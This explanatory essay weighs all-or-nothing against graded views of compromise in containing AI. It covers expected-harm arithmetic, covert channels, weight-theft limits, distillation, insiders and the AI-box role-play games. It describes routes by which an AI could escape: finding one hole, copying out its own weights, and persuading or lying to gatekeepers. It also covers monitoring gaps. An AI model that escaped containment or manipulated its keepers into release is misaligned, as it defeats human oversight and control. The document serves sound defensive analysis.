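# All-or-nothing and graded assumptions about compromise in arguments for containing AI

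## What total and graded compromise mean, and how each enters expected harm

AI containment is any measure that limits what an AI system can reach, send or change, whatever the system tries to do. A developer may cut a model off from the internet, give it a copy of a database instead of the real one, or require a person to approve each payment it makes. People use such measures when they do not fully trust a system or want to test it safely on something dangerous. The measures have flaws, and AI systems have become good at finding flaws in software. Much of the argument about containment is therefore about whether a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running a program, is worth having if a strong model can sometimes escape it.

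Specialists disagree about whether a sandbox is enough to contain an AI agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, passes on a warning from the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer) will not hold a modern AI agent with hacking skills. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, tries to assess the wider dispute. Someone who thinks a sandbox is not enough can still want one. To conclude that it is not worth having, they also need a belief about what happens once the agent is out.

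AI safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners are divided over that belief. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) reports a clash between the two communities over how to keep AI under control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that safety researchers treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume an endless list of risks follows from it, while security practitioners mostly see companies that skipped basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan reject that assumption, so their summary of the safety view is a critic's, but it does show where the two groups disagree.

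The two sides also mean different things by "compromised". One calls a sandbox compromised as soon as a program has left it, even once, by any route. The other means that an intruder controls everything the sandbox protected. Here, a *breach* is the crossing of one boundary that its builders meant to hold, whether or not harm follows. *Compromise* is the state after a breach, meaning which systems, data or decisions the intruder now controls. The *total-compromise assumption* is that any breach counts as the loss of everything the boundary protected. The *graded-compromise assumption* is that breaches differ in reach, duration and damage, and that one should weigh them by degree.

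Four bodies of work supply most of the arguments:

- *Boxing* means confining a possibly hostile and possibly superhuman AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, defines a box as a collection of failsafes that confine a system away from the outside world, so that an AI with unrestricted internet access sits in a box with no failsafes at all.
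- *Sandboxing* comes from ordinary computer security, where a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources, in the definition that Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, start from. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, uses sandboxes to observe what AI agents can do without real-world harm, and has built a benchmark of whether agents can break out.
- *Security engineering* is the wider craft of building systems that withstand attack. Its practitioners plan for the intruder who gets in: Microsoft's *Prevent or reduce business damage from a breach* advises organisations to prevent attacks as far as possible and, after a breach, to minimise the damage.
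- *Control research* applies that craft to AI systems that may be working against their operators. A talk to security specialists, *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, proposes treating AI as a source of insider threat, much as a bank plans for a dishonest clerk.

AI companies' safety policies often use "containment" more broadly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that applies the word mainly to information security measures that control who has access to a model, and also to containing the model itself where the concern is loss of control. Preventing theft of a model is a different task from preventing its escape, but both raise the question of whether compromise is all-or-nothing or graded.

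### Certainty, spread and severity

People who hold the total-compromise assumption usually run three claims together:

- *Certainty*: a capable enough adversary will breach the boundary.
- *Spread*: one breach gives access to everything.
- *Severity*: any breach causes the full harm.

A compromise can be certain without being total in spread or severity. Designers who follow *zero trust*, as NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* describe it, assume that a breach is inevitable or has probably happened already. They then check every request for access, from inside or outside the network, to contain the damage automatically. They would have no reason to do this if they thought a certain breach had to be total.

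The certainty assumption may also hold for only some routes out. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a layer between an AI and the outside world, with a machine-checked proof that no sequence of actions the AI submits through the layer produces a boundary event in the formal model that falls outside the policy. The sandbox, the operating system's kernel and the hardware beneath the layer are audited but have no such proof, so an intruder might still get out through them.

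The probability of a breach also depends on the period considered. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox has a 10 per cent chance of breach each month, independently of other months. The chance of at least one breach is then 72 per cent within a year and 99.8 per cent within five. Someone thinking of a single month can therefore correctly call a breach unlikely, while someone thinking of five years can correctly call it practically certain.

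Whether spread holds depends on how a system is laid out inside. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) criticise networks defended only at the edge, since "once attackers breach the perimeter, further lateral movement is unhindered". (Lateral movement is an intruder's passage from one internal system to the next.) They compare such a network to an airport where everyone who has passed the security check can move around the boarding area and counts as trusted. When a network has only that one check, spread is close to true. Rose and colleagues would move the checks nearer to each resource and make the trusted area as small as possible, so that permission to use one resource does not bring permission to use another. Determining whether spread holds for an AI sandbox therefore requires examining its particular design.

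Spread can also be true when the other two claims are false. If an office network has no internal checks but sits behind a firewall that nobody ever gets through, spread is true and certainty is false. An intruder who does get through may have access to everything and still not cause the full harm, because the network holds only harmless files such as holiday calendars, or because the staff cut the intruder off in the first minute. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, treats a failure and a harm as different events because people can stop a failure before it hurts anyone.

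Severity by itself is rarer. For example, an agency might keep the name of one informant on each of twenty separate, well-guarded computers. A breach is unlikely, and an intruder who gets into one computer gains no access to the other nineteen. But the intruder still learns the informant's name, so the harm is complete.

The LessWrong post on boxing describes the severity of an AI escape plainly, saying that "the game is over" if the AI gets past all the failsafes before the team notices. This does not cover an AI that has defeated only two of five failsafes, or one that the team catches on its way out. Severity therefore applies only to full, unnoticed escape, and the reasoning up to that point is graded, so someone who accepts it could still want to add another failsafe.

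### Expected harm as a sum over states

Engineers have a standard way to put such claims on one scale. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick the idea of a risk as a triplet: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *Expected harm* turns a list of triplets into one number, by multiplying each outcome's probability by its harm and adding up the results. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a statistical framework for monitoring AI systems, define AI risk in just this way, over a stated period:

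expected harm = Σ p(s) × h(s)

Here s is one of the possible states, p(s) is the probability of ending up in s, and h(s) is the harm in that state. The probabilities add up to 1.

A *layer* is one protective measure among several, such as a network boundary, a monitor, or the model's own good conduct. Good conduct counts as a layer but not as containment, since it gives no protection against a model that tries to do harm. A layer can lower expected harm by making a bad state less likely, as a firewall does, or less harmful, as a spending limit does. *Recoverability*, meaning whether and how easily people can undo a compromise and regain control, mostly affects the harm in the bad state, h(s), which is smaller if a database is lost for an afternoon than if it is lost for good.

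*Defence in depth* means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself cause the harm. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* collects similar official definitions from various countries. Anthropic, an AI developer, describes its aim as "many largely-independent lines of defense". The degree of independence matters because a *common-cause failure*, a single condition that defeats several layers at once, can make two layers worth little more than one.

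Srivastava writes the expected loss from one kind of failure as a product of three factors: the probability of the failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. Assuming that compromise is certain sets the first factor to 1. Spread and severity raise the other two but don't correspond to them exactly, because the middle factor is about whether failure leads to harm, while spread is about access. Each factor needs its own evidence. For the middle one, the evidence comes from tests that begin after the failure has happened, so testers who want to know how much an inner layer reduces the chance of harm have to start their intruder inside the outer layer.

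Srivastava also points out that harm can occur without any failure, through misuse or through a system doing what its owners intended. A full sum would therefore include some harm in the "no breach" state, which the example below leaves out.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a sandbox has one outer boundary, and the chance of a breach over some fixed period is 0.1. If a breach happens, the chance that it spreads to everything else is 0.2. A breach that doesn't spread does 1 unit of harm, and one that spreads does 100 units. These numbers are invented for illustration.

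There are three states. No breach has probability 0.9 and harm 0. A breach without spread has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and contributes 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 to expected harm. A breach with spread has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and contributes 0.02 × 100 = 2. Expected harm is 2.08, and about 96 per cent of it comes from a breach with spread, even though that is the less likely kind of breach.

If a second layer inside the first halves the chance of spread to 0.1, the probabilities of the two bad states become 0.09 and 0.01, and expected harm falls to 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. The second layer removes nearly half of the expected harm, even though it doesn't make a breach less likely.

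Given the same facts, someone who counts every breach as 100 calculates an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 both before and after the second layer is added, so the layer appears worthless. The table gives the result under each premise and compares adding the second layer with using the same effort to halve the chance of a breach.

| Premise | Outer boundary only | Second layer added | Chance of breach halved instead |
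|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, with the numbers above | 2.08 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Certainty alone (a breach always happens) | 20.8 | 10.9 | impossible |
| Spread alone (every breach reaches everything) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Severity alone (every breach does 100) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| All three claims | 100 | 100 | impossible |

If the boundary is certain to fail and nothing else changes, the second layer becomes ten times as valuable, preventing 9.9 units of expected harm instead of 0.99. Zero trust rests on this arithmetic, which contradicts the common inference that nothing is worth doing once a boundary is sure to fail.

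Spread and severity produce identical rows for different reasons. Under spread, the second layer does not stop the intruder from moving, whereas under severity it may well do so, but only after the harm is done. An attack exercise on the network would help test the spread claim, while the severity claim depends on what the protected things are and what someone could do with any one of them. Either claim also favours spending more on the outer wall, because halving the chance of a breach reduces expected harm by 5 units under spread or severity, but by only 1.04 under the graded premise.

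If all three claims hold, neither measure in the table helps. The only remaining option is to lower the 100 by keeping dangerous tools and data out of the AI's reach.

High stakes do not, by themselves, favour the total-compromise assumption. If the harm of a breach with spread rises from 100 to 10,000, expected harm is 200.08 with the outer boundary alone and 100.09 with the second layer. The second layer then reduces expected harm by about 100 units, up from about 1. People who find it absurd to put a number on a catastrophe can compare probabilities instead: the second layer cuts the chance of the worst state from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Srivastava does something similar for harms with no natural scale, estimating the chance that harm reaches a given level rather than averaging.

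If nobody can recover from the worst state, the risk of reaching it accumulates over time. Suppose the example describes one month among many, and the months are independent. The chance of reaching the worst state within a year is then about 22 per cent without the second layer and 11 per cent with it. Over many decades both figures approach 100 per cent, but the second layer doubles the average time before the worst state is reached, from 50 months to 100. The value of that delay depends on how people use it.

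Listing the states is a harder problem for the formula. If the things a freed AI could do are endless, as the safety researchers in Kapoor and Narayanan's account suppose, any list will miss some. A cautious analyst can group the missing ones into a single state and assign it the maximum harm, which applies the total-compromise assumption only to the unknown part. Srivastava's method has a comparable rule. It classes a consequence as high based on what could happen with no controls in place. Adding a control does not lower the class, which determines how strict the review must be. This rule seems sound for setting the strictness of a review, but it would be a poor estimate of expected harm because it deliberately leaves out the controls.

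The second layer is worthless if the adversary always defeats it. The chance of spread then stays at 0.2 with or without the layer, and expected harm is 2.08 either way. The graded calculation supports the pessimist's conclusion in this case, but only for this adversary and this layer. The AI-box argument extends that conclusion to every layer people could build against a superior intelligence. A common-cause failure can also make the second layer worthless against a much weaker adversary, if whatever opened the outer boundary opens the inner one as well. The figure to estimate is therefore the chance of spread once a breach has happened, given an intruder good enough to cause one. An analyst who puts even odds on the second layer being useless against such an intruder should credit it with half the saving it would otherwise provide, or about 0.5 units.

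## Covert channels and stolen model weights: leaks measured in bits per second

Computer scientists had to choose between total and graded views of compromise long before anyone tried to contain an AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns, such as a rented tax program. The customer can tell from wrong answers that the program has done its job badly, but will generally see no sign that it has passed the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*. He set the strict standard that a solution must stop any confined program from leaking data, even if confinement also stops the program from working.

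Some of the routes Lampson listed are obvious, such as a message to the owner or a file left where the owner can read it. A less obvious one is the bill for the service, which the owner has to receive and whose amount can carry information. A program also affects how busy the computer is, which other programs can observe. Lampson called a route like the computer's workload a *covert channel*, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all".

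Lampson defined confinement in all-or-nothing terms, then offered a graded substitute because of the cost. Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but he thought this rule "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed instead to list every channel and block each one, though he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all. To block a covert channel, the customer would specify in advance how the program may affect it, and the operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson warned that enforcement could be expensive. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, he suggested a cheaper option, which is to put an upper bound on the capacity of the covert channels.

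According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the security researcher Steven Lipner also concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels would bring a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", although designers could close routes such as files and bills with little loss of efficiency. One possible remedy was to show each program an artificial clock that depends only on its own activity, but it was unclear whether this could work, since users can also tell the time without the computer.

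### How the Orange Book graded covert channels

The US Department of Defense (1985) made the graded approach official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which engineers know as the Orange Book. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives developers of systems that hold classified or sensitive information three figures:

- A channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second has a "high" bandwidth, and such systems should not contain one.
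- A channel that carries less than 1 bit per second at most is acceptable in most settings.
- Wherever possible, administrators should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

The Department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and it did not think a computer should be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device put it out. It chose the lower figures because many slow channels lie deep in a system's design, and removing them would slow the system down for legitimate users. Where removing a channel of 1 bit per second or more would slow the system too much, an audit at least lets administrators detect a serious leak and deal with it.

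These thresholds depend only on speed, but the harm from a leak also depends on the size of the secret. The table shows how long each of four secrets would take to leak at the Orange Book's two main thresholds.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one of a million people is an informant | 20 | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 256 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
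| A ten-page memo of 30,000 characters | 240,000 | 2.8 days | 40 minutes |
| A 2-terabyte file of model weights | 16 trillion | about 500,000 years | about 5,000 years |

A channel at the edge of what the Orange Book tolerates, 1 bit per second, can leak an encryption key in just over four minutes. Even at 1 bit every 10 seconds, the leak takes 43 minutes. Anyone who has the key can read whatever it protects, so the key's owner is right to treat an open channel as a total loss. For the owner of the weight file, the 1-bit-per-second channel is trivial, because in a year it would leak about 0.0002 per cent of the file.

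### Security levels for model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The thief avoids nearly all of the expense, and the owner cannot take the weights back.

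Unauthorised use of a model is easier to undo than theft of its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's summary of the company's own report, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key in April 2026 that let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the contractors never had the weights, the company could end the compromise by cutting off their access.

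RAND interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. From the third level up, it also asked for a number of independent layers of security.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | none specified |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks | none specified |
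| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, which again treats compromise as certain, though only for one class of attacker.

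Later work has mostly developed the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres that aims at RAND's highest level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's 2026 safety policy name SL4. RAND has also added a parallel set of levels for training methods and other know-how, which take up much less data than weights.

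### Limits on outbound data

Model weights take far longer to leak than an encryption key because the file is so much larger. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights inside an environment that limits total output to, for example, less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. RAND's example is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 890 bits per second (RAND writes "about 100 bits per second", apparently a slip for bytes), or nearly nine times the rate considered high in the Orange Book. At that speed, an encryption key would leak in under a third of a second, while 2 terabytes of weights would take about 570 years.

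Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) calls these limits *egress bandwidth controls* and describes them as preliminary and experimental, whereas many of the other new controls follow established practice. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, so an attempt to copy the weights should show up as unusual traffic, which security systems can block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until theft before detection became very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". Like zero trust, this approach is designed for a breach that has already happened. The limits would also slow down a model that tried to copy out its own weights,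 a risk that Anthropic assessed in its February 2026 risk report.

The outbound limits were still in place in 2026. In the February report, Anthropic says they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic lists them again among ten security controls in the August report, according to ai.rud.is, but it blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the limits have a known weakness.

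Anthropic described the limits in 2025 as a step towards *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the outside world. By May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

### What a slower transfer is worth

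Anthropic's descriptions of the limits don't include a speed, so any calculation requires an assumed one. Suppose an intruder has reached a 2-terabyte weight file and starts to copy it out, and the defenders have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing on each day of the transfer. If the transfer takes T days (the file size divided by the speed), the chance that the intruder finishes unseen is 0.95 to the power T.

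| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 39% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.0075% |

If the transfer takes ten times as long, the intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed becomes the tenth power of what it was, which is why the last row is so much lower than the one above it. A limit does little good if the transfer still takes much less time than the 20 days defenders need, on average, to notice it in this example.

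The harm, by contrast, is close to all-or-nothing. RAND thought it unclear whether a small share of the weights, such as 1 per cent, would be meaningfully useful to anyone. If a complete theft does 100 units of harm and an incomplete one does none, the expected harm once copying has begun is about 99, 39 or 0.0075 units, depending on the limit. Unlike under the severity claim, the full harm comes only when the transfer is complete, so a layer that delays completion is very valuable. RAND also expected the stolen weights to be less useful if the delay was long enough.

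The result depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent daily chance of detection, which the calculation applies at every speed. Defenders who look for unusual traffic may find a small flow harder to notice than a large one. If the chance fell in proportion to the speed, it would be 0.5 per cent a day at 1 megabit per second, and the intruder would finish unseen about 40 per cent of the time, about as often as at 10 megabits. The slower limit would then only delay the theft. Defenders therefore also need ways to detect an intruder that do not depend on the volume of traffic. In 2024 Anthropic planned to set traps that included fake model weights, which could reveal an intruder before any large transfer began.

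The chances of detection on different days may not be independent either. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the relevant monitor is not working, the intruder has at least a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed, however slow the transfer. Long gaps in monitoring do happen. ai.rud.is reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of what they would have flagged. Those classifiers have nothing to do with outbound data, but the gap lasted eleven months, longer than the six months needed for the slowest transfer in the table. The figures also assume that someone who notices the transfer stops it. Detection without response is one of the problems in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face,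 a company that hosts AI models.

### Compression and smaller models

An imperfect copy of a model can be useful to a thief. RAND advised defenders to assume that a stolen copy would keep only 4 bits per weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. If the owner stores each weight in 16 bits, 2 terabytes shrink to 500 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes 46 days, and the chance of finishing undetected rises from 0.0075 per cent to about 9 per cent. Many models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. For these reasons, RAND recommended treating the file as at most a tenth of its actual size. A 200-gigabyte file takes 18.5 days to transfer at 1 megabit per second, which raises the intruder's chance to 39 per cent.

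Defenders can offset compression by lowering the limit by the same factor, here to 100 kilobits per second, if their staff can still work under it. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to it.

A limit on the total amount released protects the weights much better than a limit on each person. RAND suggested that each approved researcher might have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One account would need almost 17 years to release 200 gigabytes, but an intruder who controlled all 50 would need four months. Fifty full quotas also add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of a 2-terabyte file, far above RAND's own example of 1 per cent.

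Compressing the weights changes the numbers in the argument but not its reasoning, as long as dangerous models remain large. A 10-gigabyte model would take 22 hours to leak at 1 megabit per second. RAND accepted that output limits may become unworkable if much smaller models gain capabilities that would be dangerous to spread.

### Distillation from a model's answers

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller never accesses the weights and can get the outputs as an ordinary customer, so the information leaves by a route the company opened on purpose. In Lampson's terms, this is a legitimate channel, like the bill.

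According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report in which it assesses distillation attacks counts one as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and brings a real improvement on high-risk tests in coding, hacking or biology. If we assume that transcripts average 50 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total 500 megabytes, or 0.025 per cent of a 2-terabyte weights file. A limit designed to stop the whole file from leaving would hardly affect a transfer of that size.

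Anthropic tries to make each transcript less useful to a distiller by summarising the model's reasoning and having a smaller model paraphrase much of what the main model writes between tool calls. It tested these defences by training base models on real transcripts with and without them. The protected transcripts improved the models clearly less on coding and hacking tests, but results in biology were mixed. The paraphrasing covered only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

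Distillation fits the graded assumption better than weight theft does, because the loss can be measured by how much the copy improves. Anthropic expects weight theft to become relatively more attractive as it closes off distillation and other legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities.

### Training methods and other small secrets

Some of an AI company's secrets would fit on a page. RAND left model architecture, the design of a network before training, out of its 2024 security levels partly because an engineer can memorize it and take it elsewhere. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to training techniques and design know-how, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. A description of 5,000 characters is 40,000 bits, which would take 0.04 seconds to send at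 1 megabit per second, and no limit on data transfer that leaves the connection usable would stop it.

The total-compromise assumption is correct for a single secret of this size, as it was for the encryption key. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on *compartmentalisation*, dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. Their five levels run from ordinary need-to-know rules to isolated facilities, with restrictions on travel and communication. The size of the loss then depends on how many secrets one breach exposes, rather than on time, as it does with an outbound limit.

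A thief who steals a training method, unlike one who steals a weight file, also needs data and a large amount of computing power to produce a working model. The theft may shorten a company's lead without immediately giving anyone a dangerous model.

### Insiders who carry out disks

A network limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes. The limit also protects only the copies behind it. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND made the more general point that guarding one copy well does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

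Other controls address insiders. Under Anthropic's two-party rule, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. RAND's SL3 proposal would let at most 20 people copy the weights. It would also require training staff to report suspicious behaviour, citing a US Defense Department finding that colleagues had noticed something concerning in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out. That figure covers only people who were caught, so it probably overstates how often colleagues notice.

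RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 have similar names but differ on insiders. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including those with access to the weights, while ASL-3 covers only basic insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", a category that includes anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore doesn't cover the people best placed to carry the weights out on a disk, although the two-party rule still makes this harder for them.

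For researchers who need unrestricted access to weights, RAND suggests a room with no network connection, where guards check that no storage device enters or leaves. Researchers could still take out whatever they remember or write down. That is too little to leak terabytes of weights, but it could be enough to leak a training method. RAND also warns that it may become harder over time to ensure that nobody is carrying digital equipment. Anthropic's 2026 prototype of an isolated environment mostly tested how much the isolation would reduce productivity, and did not focus on comparable physical security. In October 2026, the company added physical security at its data centres to its roadmap, in a group of goals due by July 2027.

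## The AI-box debate: does superior intelligence make every boundary worthless?

Companies design outbound limits and guarded rooms mainly against human thieves. In the AI-box debate, the threat is the AI itself, which starts inside the boundary and may be far more intelligent than anyone guarding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the pessimistic case in a short dialogue in 2002. One speaker proposes to keep a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that "Humans are not secure", however much security they put on the box. In this speaker's view, the box might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but a "transhuman" AI, which thinks faster and better than people do, would persuade its keepers to release it.

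### The one-hole argument

The full argument for total compromise has five steps. The table matches each step to the claims of certainty, spread and severity.

| Step | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The boxed system is more intelligent than its keepers | Certainty of escape, and spread afterwards |
| It needs only one hole, while the keepers must close them all | Certainty |
| The keepers cannot list the holes | Certainty |
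| People are part of the boundary, and people can be persuaded | Certainty |
| Nobody can reverse an escape | Severity |

The claim that one hole is enough rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a wall has 1,000 places where a hole might be, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of having a hole the AI can use. The chance that the wall has no usable hole is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. Even if a keeper checks 900 of the places perfectly, there is still a 63 per cent chance of a usable hole among the other 100.

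This calculation assumes a single wall. If the AI has to pass through several walls in turn, it needs a hole in each, and its chance of escape is the product of the chances for each wall, provided the walls don't share a weakness. With three walls that each have a 63 per cent chance of a usable hole, the AI escapes 25 per cent of the time. The argument that escape is certain because "one hole is enough" therefore also assumes that the AI will find a hole in every wall.

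Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defend that belief in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare people facing a superintelligence to Aztecs who see a European ship arrive and don't know that guns exist. The Aztecs could not have listed guns among the dangers to prepare for, however carefully they thought. Similarly, a keeper who has closed every known hole cannot count the holes that depend on undiscovered science.

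The book also contains the severity step, in which Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI could overpower humanity from the time after. Engineers can learn from mistakes only in the earlier period, so their methods have to work the first time in the later one. The step applies only to an AI that can use its freedom to take control permanently. A weaker AI that escapes might be caught and shut down, and its keepers would then learn about a hole in their containment.

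The argument offers the least support for spread, the step from escaping the box to controlling everything outside it. Most of the argument is about the escape, and it assumes that control follows from intelligence alone. That may be true of a system vastly more capable than all of humanity together, but one only somewhat more capable than its keepers would still face other defenders, other AI systems and other security barriers.

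### Would the design be safe if the AI were all-powerful?

Yudkowsky's own advice to designers also includes containment. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asks them to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be catastrophic, the design has a bug, even if nobody expects the AI to gain that much power. He compares this to rocket software that would crash when four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the software even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years.

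A team might plan to watch its AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. This plan fails the test because it relies on the gain being slow enough for a person to react. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that detects its own new abilities and pauses until its programmers approve them.

The test deliberately applies the total-compromise assumption to help design the AI's motives. Yudkowsky then has designers assume the opposite, that the motives have gone wrong, and add fallback measures that could still prevent "total catastrophe" if the AI has realistic amounts of power. For example, they might put the AI's hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, even though they have already built the AI not to want unapproved contact with the outside.

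In an invented example, if the AI's motives go wrong with probability 0.2, and the cage fails against a badly motivated AI with probability 0.7, the chance that both fail is 0.14. The cage is poor, but it removes 30 per cent of the risk. A designer who assumes the cage will fail works on lowering the 0.2, and one who assumes the motives will fail works on lowering the 0.7. Both assumptions are useful for design, but neither is a good estimate of the total risk.

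Yudkowsky's test therefore supports ranking an AI's good motives above boxes as a safeguard. It gives no reason to leave out the boxes, unless a team would use them as an excuse to accept worse motives in the AI.

### The role-play games

In the 2002 dialogue, the speaker who favours the box can't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would change their mind. Yudkowsky offered to test such people in a game. One player acts as the AI and the other as a gatekeeper who can release it, and they talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out.

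Yudkowsky played the first two games with no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and wrote a fuller set afterwards. Several of Yudkowsky's rules favour the gatekeeper:

- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The release has to be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

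Others favour the AI:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, and cannot destroy the AI before then for arguing that it should go free.
- There is only one gatekeeper, who has both the ability and the right to release the AI and may not consult friends or a committee.
- The AI player may lie, and also decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say that it has supplied one.

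Nathan Russell, the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean, the gatekeeper in July, both let the AI out. If they had kept it in, Yudkowsky would have had to pay them $10 and $20 respectively. According to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article that is openly hostile to Yudkowsky, a later round of three games had stakes of up to $5,000, which the gatekeeper would pay if the AI got out. Yudkowsky won the first game, lost the other two and then stopped, disliking "the person I turned into when I started to lose".

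Justin Corwin, another participant in these discussions, played 26 games as the AI with no time limit. He approached the gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him. LessWrong gives no separate score for Corwin and reports only that the two players won on "many - but not all" occasions.

Later players had mixed results too. Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, lost a game to a gatekeeper called Alexei after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. Alexei had paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if the AI had won, with the winnings going to MIRI. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses.

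### What the games are evidence for

Yudkowsky's opponents claimed that a determined gatekeeper can always say no. One honest loss is enough to refute that claim, and the games produced several. The losing gatekeepers faced only another human with a few hours to persuade them. A more persuasive AI with months to work would presumably do better against the same people.

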